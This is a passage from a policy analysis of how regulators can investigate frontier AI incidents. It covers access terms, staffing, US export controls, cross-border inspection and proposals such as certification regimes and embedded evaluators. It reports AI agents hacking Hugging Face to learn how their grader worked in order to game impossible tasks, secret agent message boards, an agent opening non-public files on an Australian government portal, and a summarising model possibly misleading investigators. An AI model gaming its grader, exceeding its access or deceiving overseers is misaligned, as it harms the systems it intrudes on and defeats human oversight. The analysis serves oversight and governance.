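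OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they hid anything, how they cooperated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to prevent a repeat, or how training had produced the behaviour.

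The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs. OpenAI provided some of that access.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
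| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the internal model by then either. But without it, nobody outside the company could repeat the events or test what the model would have done in slightly different conditions.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 that OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their files. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A regulator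 could use the same check whenever a company chooses which records to hand over.

The investigators found that the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers, so guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the motive.

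They also acknowledged weaknesses in their work. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. Sol made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Regulators with few staff will face the same choice between reading a small sample themselves and trusting a model to read everything.

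OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report. The investigators could still describe the terms, and they said that, apart from the cuts they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for incidents above a certain severity.

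The criticism of the terms is fair, mainly because of what they excluded. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI also saw warning signs weeks before the breach, as Axios reported. An accident investigator would want to know who saw those signs and what they did next, but the agreed questions did not cover that. Still, OpenAI opened its records within weeks, though no known law required it to let these researchers in, and a stricter demand might have led to a long argument between lawyers.

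### What public authorities obtained

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew, The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports. The AI Office later asked for more information than the companies had volunteered, and California's subpoena revealed losses of control that OpenAI had not made public.

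As far as is publicly known, no regulator has read the agents' transcripts in bulk, worked at OpenAI's offices or tried to run the internal model. Three private researchers with no legal powers had closer access to the evidence than any public authority. The AI Office could perhaps have demanded some of the same material from August onwards, depending on how far the Act covers testing, but it would also have needed staff and computing power to read it.

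### Who has the people to inspect

The table compares five kinds of agency. Start-up budgets are the best comparison available for the British and American institutes, but they are old. The American figure is only a rough guide to scale because it comes from a weak source, Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*.

| Body | Staff for frontier models | Budget and computing | Pay | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
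| EU AI Office | 36 to just over 40 | EU budget, with a legal duty to provide "adequate" resources; computing unclear | EU scales, with contract posts for recent vacancies | Can require documents and access to models |
| UK AISI | Over 150 in an early count | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023; can use national supercomputers | Civil service, with extra for specialists | Whatever developers agree to |
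| CAISI (US) | Unclear | About $10 million in 2023; computing unclear | Federal scales | Whatever developers agree to |
| California attorney general | An AI expert and some technologists planned | Part of the office's general budget; computing unclear | State scales | Subpoenas, but no right under SB 53 to test a model |
| Ordinary market surveillance authority | Often none yet | National budget; computing unclear | National scales | Documents and premises for AI systems, but not for another company's model |

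Published staff numbers for the AI Office vary because some cover the whole office and others only certain units. The European Commission gives more than 125 for the whole office, and Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140. Those totals include people who work on robotics, health and support for innovation. The two units that enforce the Act have 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people in July. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, Virkkunen told Parliament that the unit had more than 40, most with technical backgrounds.

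Thirty-six people is about four for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety questions in August. Suppose a full inspection takes 60 expert-weeks, as in the earlier invented example. If all 36 worked only on inspections for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 26. If they spent half their time on legal work, incidents and meetings, they could complete about 13. Ten companies could easily release more than 13 models in a year.

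The EU AI Office is adding staff slowly. At the end of July the Associated Press reported that the office was adding a team of 38. Politis describes about 40 new posts in the two enforcement units that should become available during 2027. These are probably the same jobs, so many of the new staff may not have started yet. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has hired good people, including a researcher from Google and another from UK AISI. But applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant when the article was published. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

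UK AISI probably still has the largest public team. An opinion piece in European Business Review by a member of the European Parliament put the team at over 150 people when the EU had about a fifth of that capacity.

National authorities in the EU are weaker still. By November 2026, 16 member states had missed the deadline to appoint theirs. Six of them, including Austria and Belgium, had not chosen one, and the other ten had made only preliminary decisions, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. These authorities need enough expertise to recognise when a fault in a product might come from the underlying model, so that they know to ask the AI Office, but they don't need to evaluate frontier models themselves.

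### Ways to add capacity

Countries could pool their experts. If each of the EU's 27 national authorities hired three people who could evaluate models, none would have a complete team. Together they would have 81 people, enough for two teams of 40, and the second team could check the first team's work with different methods. The EU's scientific panel is a small version of such a pool and supports national authorities as well as the AI Office, according to Verdict. But panel members have other jobs and can't replace full-time inspectors. In a larger pool, governments would have to agree on which models to examine first, and a small country might wait a long time for help with a problem that only its own citizens had noticed.

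Hiring outside evaluators is quicker. METR and Redwood had people who could start within days, which few public agencies could match. But these organisations usually rely on developers for access, and an evaluator that upsets a company may lose access to its next model. A regulator can remove much of that pressure by paying the evaluator and using its own legal powers to obtain access. The regulator still needs staff who can tell a thorough test from a poor one, or it will depend on its contractor as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

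Secondments would let regulators borrow people for a year or two. An official from an AI institute could teach a national authority how to read test logs and learn more about what evidence a court needs. This would suit UK AISI, which has more testers, and the AI Office, which has legal powers, provided they agree on how to protect companies' secrets. Borrowing staff from developers would bring in more recent knowledge, but someone who expects to return to a company shouldn't inspect it or its rivals. Some proposals would place independent evaluators inside the companies.

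Companies could pay for supervision through a compulsory fee, as the largest online platforms already do under the EU's Digital Services Act. If the AI Office hired 100 more evaluators at €200,000 each per year, including computing, the bill would be €20 million a year. Split equally among ten developers, that would be €2 million each, or 0.01% of a €20 billion turnover. Unlike PIP, the developers could not choose their inspector or withhold payment after a bad result, so the fee need not make inspectors lenient.

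Money won't quickly produce experienced evaluators, and public pay scales may still prevent an agency from hiring those who exist. A fee would help most if lawmakers also let the agency pay specialists more and buy its own computing time, so that regulators investigating the next breach don't have to ask the company involved for $400,000 in credits to read the evidence.

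## Can a regulator inspect a model that is built and held in another country?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026 it emerged that the US government might have to agree as well.

### The dispute over British access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had let American testers examine the model beforehand but not AISI, which had never before missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, adding that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

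On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a senior official in the administration (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Asked for a justification, the official said "Because they're American companies" and described the review as the policy for every new frontier model.

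An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On the record, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (Reuters, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and that AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying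 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since had access to at least one newer OpenAI model. On 1 December it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which its staff ran both models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It isn't clear whether AISI received that model before OpenAI released it.

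The best-documented facts are that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 and that in October a British minister announced access to later models. Reports of the request come from unnamed officials in both countries. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out, and Narayan's use of "retain" does not settle the question.

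It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The link is still likely, because Anthropic said at the model's launch that it was coordinating with the US government on access for international partners.

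The security reason is plausible, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker, and a government would want to fix its own systems before more people can use the model. But an American review can take a long time if the reviewers are short of staff. The federal testing centre, CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. It had no permanent head in early November and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Other parts of the US government test models too, but a rule that the US goes first could still make AISI wait for the smaller CAISI.

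### Eighteen days in June

The US government had already imposed a much broader restriction that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the order did not exempt British users.

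Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule in the export regulations that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used the second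 rule to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer receives answers but never the weights or the source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The department could argue that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy of it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because, under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

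A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the requirement for both models. The restriction lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal probably left little for a court to decide, so the department could make the same argument again.

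Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities review its frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). OpenAI had a similar experience without an order. According to a single unnamed source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to partners it had approved. Mayer Brown reports that a developer, evidently OpenAI though the firm does not name it, announced the next day that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. By August, according to CNBC's sources, companies needed official approval for their lists of partners, though the White House called participation "voluntary" (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

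After June, an American developer had good reason to treat a White House request about foreign testers as more than a suggestion. The government had shown that it could take a company's best product off the market in an evening, even if its legal authority was weak.

### What a regulator can order from abroad

International law gives states more freedom to make rules about foreign conduct than to enforce them on foreign soil. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927, after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court allowed the prosecution because no rule of international law forbade it and the collision had damaged a Turkish ship. But it also said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. The EU can therefore require tests of every model sold in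 Europe, including one trained in Texas, but it can't send officials to search the Texas data centre without permission.

A regulator can instead order the company to hand over evidence or open a remote connection to the model. The AI Office's power to evaluate models works like this. An inspector in Brussels could test a model on an American server, but only if the company cooperates. If the company refuses, the regulator can punish it in Europe but still won't have inspected the model.

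The EU's AI Act makes cooperation more likely by requiring most developers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they sell a general-purpose AI model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. Officials then have a local contact and documents to review, but the representative may have few assets and no access to the model.

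A local subsidiary is more useful because it usually has money, contracts and staff, so courts can enforce fines against it and investigators can interview its employees. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. Parliament could give a British regulator the power to enter those offices and question the researchers, though Google could still keep the model's weights on servers abroad. Most American developers employ mainly sales and policy staff in Europe, and these employees may know little about how the company tests its models.

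A country can even use access to its market to secure inspections abroad. China had long prevented American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies would lose their listings if the obstruction continued. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American officials were examining audit files in Hong Kong within weeks. The threat worked because the companies wanted American investors' money and the Chinese government preferred inspections to losing it. The inspectors still needed China's consent, and the United States had the stronger position in finance. A European regulator that wanted to inspect a model in California would have to put similar pressure on the American government.

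Regulators can also ask their foreign counterparts for help. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the US Federal Trade Commission collect evidence for foreign agencies in some cases of fraud or deception, which might include a developer that lied to European customers about safety. But an agency can share only evidence that it is able to obtain. CAISI's successor has no power to demand a model, so it couldn't obtain one for a foreign regulator even if the White House wanted it to.

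### How the home state can block an inspection

Export controls are the strongest countermeasure, and their effect may depend on what the regulator asks for. The AI Office can ask for a model's weights as well as for remote access. According to the Harvard essay, handing over weights probably counts as a release of technology under American export law, but answering prompts probably doesn't. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have put weights on the list of controlled items. The Commerce Department could still restrict a single company's exports by letter, as it did in June. If Brussels demanded a developer's weights and Washington prohibited their release, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from Europe. Remote testing would be legally safer, and it would be enough for most evaluations.

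Secrecy laws can prevent a regulator from getting evidence even when the model is available. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Chinese developers that answered the AI Office's questions may therefore have needed permission, at least if Chinese officials regard the Office as a law enforcement agency. A government can also withhold its own findings. When the American testing centre stopped publishing, foreign regulators lost results they could otherwise have used.

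A foreign government can also threaten trade retaliation, as Trump did after the EU fined Google. Such threats need no legal basis in AI law, and they put pressure on the regulator's own government, which may care more about car exports than about model evaluations.

### An unpaid fine and an unknown intrusion

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022. Clearview had collected photos of faces from the internet and sold law enforcement agencies access to its database. The Garante also ordered it to delete the data it held on people in Italy. Three years later, the company had neither paid the fine nor deleted anything. Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, told a privacy conference in 2025 that Clearview had "disappeared" and never responded to the decision. He blamed the lack of any international convention that would let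 Italy enforce a fine against an American company (IAPP).

Clearview is an extreme case because it has said that it had no office or customers in Italy, so the Garante had nothing to seize there and the company had no sales to lose. Frontier developers want European customers, so they have more reason to pay. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek told the Garante that European data protection law did not apply to it, the Garante ordered its chatbot blocked in Italy. Scorza said his agency could do little more. Blocking a chatbot protects people from it but does not reveal how the company trained the model.

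The Australian case concerns a regulator's ability to detect an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. The government did not learn of it until September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed it. According to Bloomberg, it was one of the first known cases of an AI agent hacking a public agency.

Australia had no product to block, because the harm did not come from a service OpenAI was selling there. Its police could treat the intrusion as a computer crime, but the agent's logs and the people who ran it were at OpenAI, so investigators would need the company's cooperation or American help. Australia also belongs to the international network of AI institutes, but the network had no duty to report such incidents to its members and probably did not know about this one.

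California's attorney general later included the intrusion in his suit against OpenAI. Australia therefore benefited from a foreign official's powers, although he was enforcing Californian law for California's own purposes. If OpenAI had reported the incident to California in June, the state's frontier AI law would not have required anyone to tell the Australian government.

Italy knew which company had broken its law but could not make it comply, and a bigger market would have helped a great deal. Market size would hardly have helped Australia, which could not act until somebody told it about the intrusion. OpenAI had to notice the intrusion and disclose it before any penalty could matter.

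### The leverage of countries that use AI

Most countries have no frontier developer but many businesses that build products on frontier models. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call these countries "deployer states" in *Global AI Governance* and argue that they have more power than it seems. A hospital or software company that adapts a model is usually local, so the national regulator can inspect and fine it without foreign help. These businesses are mostly much smaller than the developers, so they are less able to outbid the regulator for staff. They are also numerous, and those that follow the rules want their competitors to comply too.

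Local businesses can also put pressure on developers. If a country held banks responsible for failures in the models they used, the banks would ask developers to provide test results and share the liability. A regulator could go further and forbid banks from using a model unless an independent team had examined it. No official would have to give an order to a company abroad, and a developer that refused testing would lose sales.

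Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem of regulating the developers. Some risks arise in the model, and only a handful of governments, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules abroad. They recommend that other countries form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. This is a sensible way to influence how developers test, but some government must still be able to make companies follow the standards.

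An example with invented numbers illustrates the value of a coalition. Suppose half of a developer's sales revenue in each country is profit, and giving one regulator deep access costs the developer €100 million a year, including staff time, security and delayed releases. The developer stays in a market only if its profit there exceeds this cost.

| Who demands an inspection | Annual sales there | Profit | Cost of access | Result |
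|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small country | €100 million | €50 million | €100 million | The developer leaves |
| Ten small countries, each inspecting separately | €1 billion | €500 million | €1 billion | It leaves all ten |
| Ten small countries sharing one inspection | €1 billion | €500 million | €100 million | It stays |
| The EU, with one inspection | €4 billion | €2 billion | €100 million | It stays |

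On these figures the EU has ample leverage, and so do small countries if they accept one another's inspections, provided the developer is free to decide whether to allow an inspection. If the US government forbade it, the developer would have to weigh €2 billion of European profit against prosecution at home and the loss of its American business. Few companies would defy their own government for that, so a regulator whose market is large enough to persuade a developer may still be refused an inspection if the developer's government objects.

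Nobody has tested this yet. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not demanded access to an unreleased model that the US government wanted to keep in the country. If Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 was accurate, the AI Office had no more access to it in September than AISI did, despite the Office's legal powers and the EU's market of 450 million people.

### Where market access does not help

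A developer can withdraw its product from a country, which hurts the country as well as the developer. OpenAI took ChatGPT out of Italy in 2023 but returned within weeks, after making the changes the Garante wanted. That was a good result for the regulator, but few Italian businesses depended on ChatGPT at the time. Today a sudden withdrawal could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices, as the June shutdown would have if it had lasted. A regulator is less likely to threaten a ban if its own government would be among the first to suffer.

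The threat also doesn't work if the developer isn't selling the model in that country. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain could not have made an inspection a condition of selling it there. This is likely to be most common with the most dangerous models, because developers and the US government release those to the fewest people. The threat doesn't work either for models that a company uses only internally, such as the research prototype behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A regulator in a large market could still threaten sales of the developer's other products, but only if the law there covers models that are not on sale. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does.

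Any regulator can download and test an open-weight model without asking the developer for permission, wherever the model was built. The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator that finds a dangerous capability in an open model can order local companies to stop offering it, but can't recall the copies already downloaded. The review process that the White House was finalising in August would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so American officials would not necessarily examine open models before release.

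Small countries are in the weakest position. Jamin Tan, an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, told the conference where Scorza spoke that a small nation cannot take a "take it or leave it approach to global players". Singapore has instead tried to influence how others test models, including through joint exercises with Japan. In November, UK and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation, which could include sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of the risks of advanced AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Such cooperation could help both countries make better use of any access they have, but neither government can give the other access to an American model.

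## Which changes to the model have been proposed, and what would each fix?

A national regulator may fail to enforce a frontier AI rule for three reasons. The regulator in the developer's home country may choose not to use its power to investigate. A regulator elsewhere may want to act but have no staff who can evaluate a model. Or the home government may stop the developer from admitting foreign inspectors, as the US government apparently did to the UK in September. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several changes, and how good each one looks depends on which of these problems it has to solve.

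### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. National regulators would continue to supervise companies, and the organisation would check whether those regulators were doing their job, much as FATF and ICAO do in their fields.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, would have a group of states first agree on minimum standards and a way to assess whether states meet them. An organisation would then examine each state's rules and enforcement before certifying it. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. A state might have to adopt both bans to be certified, so each new member would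 increase the pressure on countries outside. A few major players would be enough to start. The proposal excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

The proposal is attractive because a bad assessment would carry a penalty, which bank supervisors in the Basel Committee have never had. The organisation would also need fewer model experts than an inspectorate, because it would mostly study laws, budgets and enforcement records. Governments that would never give foreigners access to a model's weights might still let them read a regulator's files.

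The plan should work well on a medium-sized country that exports a lot to members and has no frontier developer, because good rules would be a small burden compared with the harm of exclusion. The United States is a much harder case. If it stayed out and engineers at a Japanese carmaker used an American model to write software, the car's supply chain would contain uncertified AI. Other members would then have to ban the car, even though Japan is a certified member. To avoid this, companies in every member country would have to give up American models. Customs officers would also need some way to find out which models a foreign manufacturer had used.

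The chip ban has a similar weakness. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, so members could not cut the United States off from Nvidia's designs. They would have more leverage over manufacturing, because a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch one makes the machines needed to make them. But Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to confront the US government over a rule about AI, and both rely on the United States for their defence.

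Members could narrow the ban to AI services, which would exempt the Japanese car. They would still lose access to the best models, and the obvious replacements are Chinese, so China would need a certificate too. I expect the organisation would come under heavy pressure to certify the United States on easy terms, because refusing would hurt its own members most.

Some founding members might not qualify either. If the standards required companies to evaluate the models they develop, countries like Canada and Japan would have to pass new laws before they could judge other countries' laws.

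### A joint supervisory team for each developer

Bank supervisors developed a less confrontational arrangement called a "supervisory college". A large international bank usually has one, chaired by its home supervisor, in which supervisors from the main host countries share information and plan joint work. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders called for a college for every significant cross-border financial firm.

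This could be applied to frontier developers, although there is no well-known blueprint for doing so. The home regulator would lead a standing team for each company, and host regulators would lend it staff. Its members would all read the same test logs and question the same engineers before a release. Each regulator would still decide under its own law whether the company had broken a rule.

Such a team might work in developers' offices, where *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might sit permanently. The paper recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, for example that developers reduce risks to an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as they learn what works. To enforce a principle this vague, officials have to judge whether the company's own approach is good enough, which is hard to do from a distance.

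Under the EU's data protection rules, other countries waited two years to see Ireland's draft decision on WhatsApp. Members of a joint team would instead see the evidence as it came in, which would make it harder for a lenient leader to let a case stall. If the leader did nothing, a host regulator could use what it had learned to open its own case, provided the team's confidentiality rules allowed this.

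Banking gives some reason for doubt, because supervisors who cooperate in normal times may stop when a crisis threatens their own countries. In September 2008 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg jointly rescued Fortis, a bank that operated in all three. Less than a week later, the Dutch government bought the Dutch business for itself. The euro area has since gone further than supervisory colleges. The European Central Bank, rather than the home country, now leads the joint teams that supervise the area's largest banks. Frontier AI has no comparable institution that covers both the United States and its main markets.

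It isn't clear who would lead the team for OpenAI or Anthropic. The federal testing centre has technical specialists but no legal powers, and California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, has few specialists. Host countries would also struggle to staff the teams. If 30 of them each sent one expert to each of ten developers' teams, they would need 300 people, several times the number who work on frontier models at the AI Office. Most countries would have to share a seat with their neighbours.

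### An international inspectorate

Countries could instead employ inspectors jointly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts from national rules, which might soon require developers to get approval for their largest training runs, let auditors into data centres and accept independent evaluations throughout training. An International AI Agency would align these rules and monitor how countries apply them. Participating countries would get access to advanced chips.

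On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for a more limited body. According to Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public. The signatories also want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. The proposal seems to leave open who would inspect a laboratory or punish a company.

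According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the letter calls some of the summer's incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and concedes that ordinary precautions could have prevented them. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has blamed the incidents mainly on engineering failures. He may be right, but containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures, so this is hardly an argument against them. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act is sufficient to handle rogue AI systems. Her claim is harder to accept while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing.

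Australia could have learned sooner about the OpenAI agent's intrusion in June through a register, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and the register's staff had passed on the warning immediately. A list published a year later would be useful to researchers but too late to help the victim much.

A permanent inspectorate would most help countries with no experts, because Kenya would receive the same findings as Germany. Each developer would also no longer have to answer dozens of separate teams. A lenient home regulator couldn't hide a result that international staff had already seen.

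An international AI agency would have difficulty getting access for its inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under agreements with states. Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, let inspectors into civilian facilities voluntarily. An AI agency set up on the same terms would have its strongest powers in countries with little to inspect. The nuclear regime also took decades to build, as the 2025 proposal acknowledges.

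### Private verifiers that several countries accept

A government could accredit a private organisation to examine models, and other governments could agree to accept its reports. California is setting up a licence for such organisations, but no foreign regulator is known to have agreed to rely on one. The UK and Canada took a small step in this direction in October, when they renewed a partnership on AI security and promised to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

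One advantage of private verifiers is that an American evaluator can examine a model in San Francisco that the US government won't let foreigners use, then send only its conclusions to regulators in London or Brussels. The weights stay in the United States, and no foreign official needs access to the model.

Developers have moved faster than governments on independent evaluation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month, the companies that signed the White House accord pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

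Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work, even though Anthropic was paying Accenture directly and already ran a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

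OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the companies' announcements, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Limits on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
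| METR | Anthropic | Risks from its models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Safety practices; details still under discussion in September | Paid by Anthropic, which is also a business partner |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Not clear | Not clear |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
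| METR | OpenAI | Alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in the company's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

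These arrangements give outsiders a much closer view than they had before the summer, but OpenAI's programme still falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

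### Who decides what an evaluator can publish

Amodei said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic disputed this account, saying that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it doesn't ask to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information.

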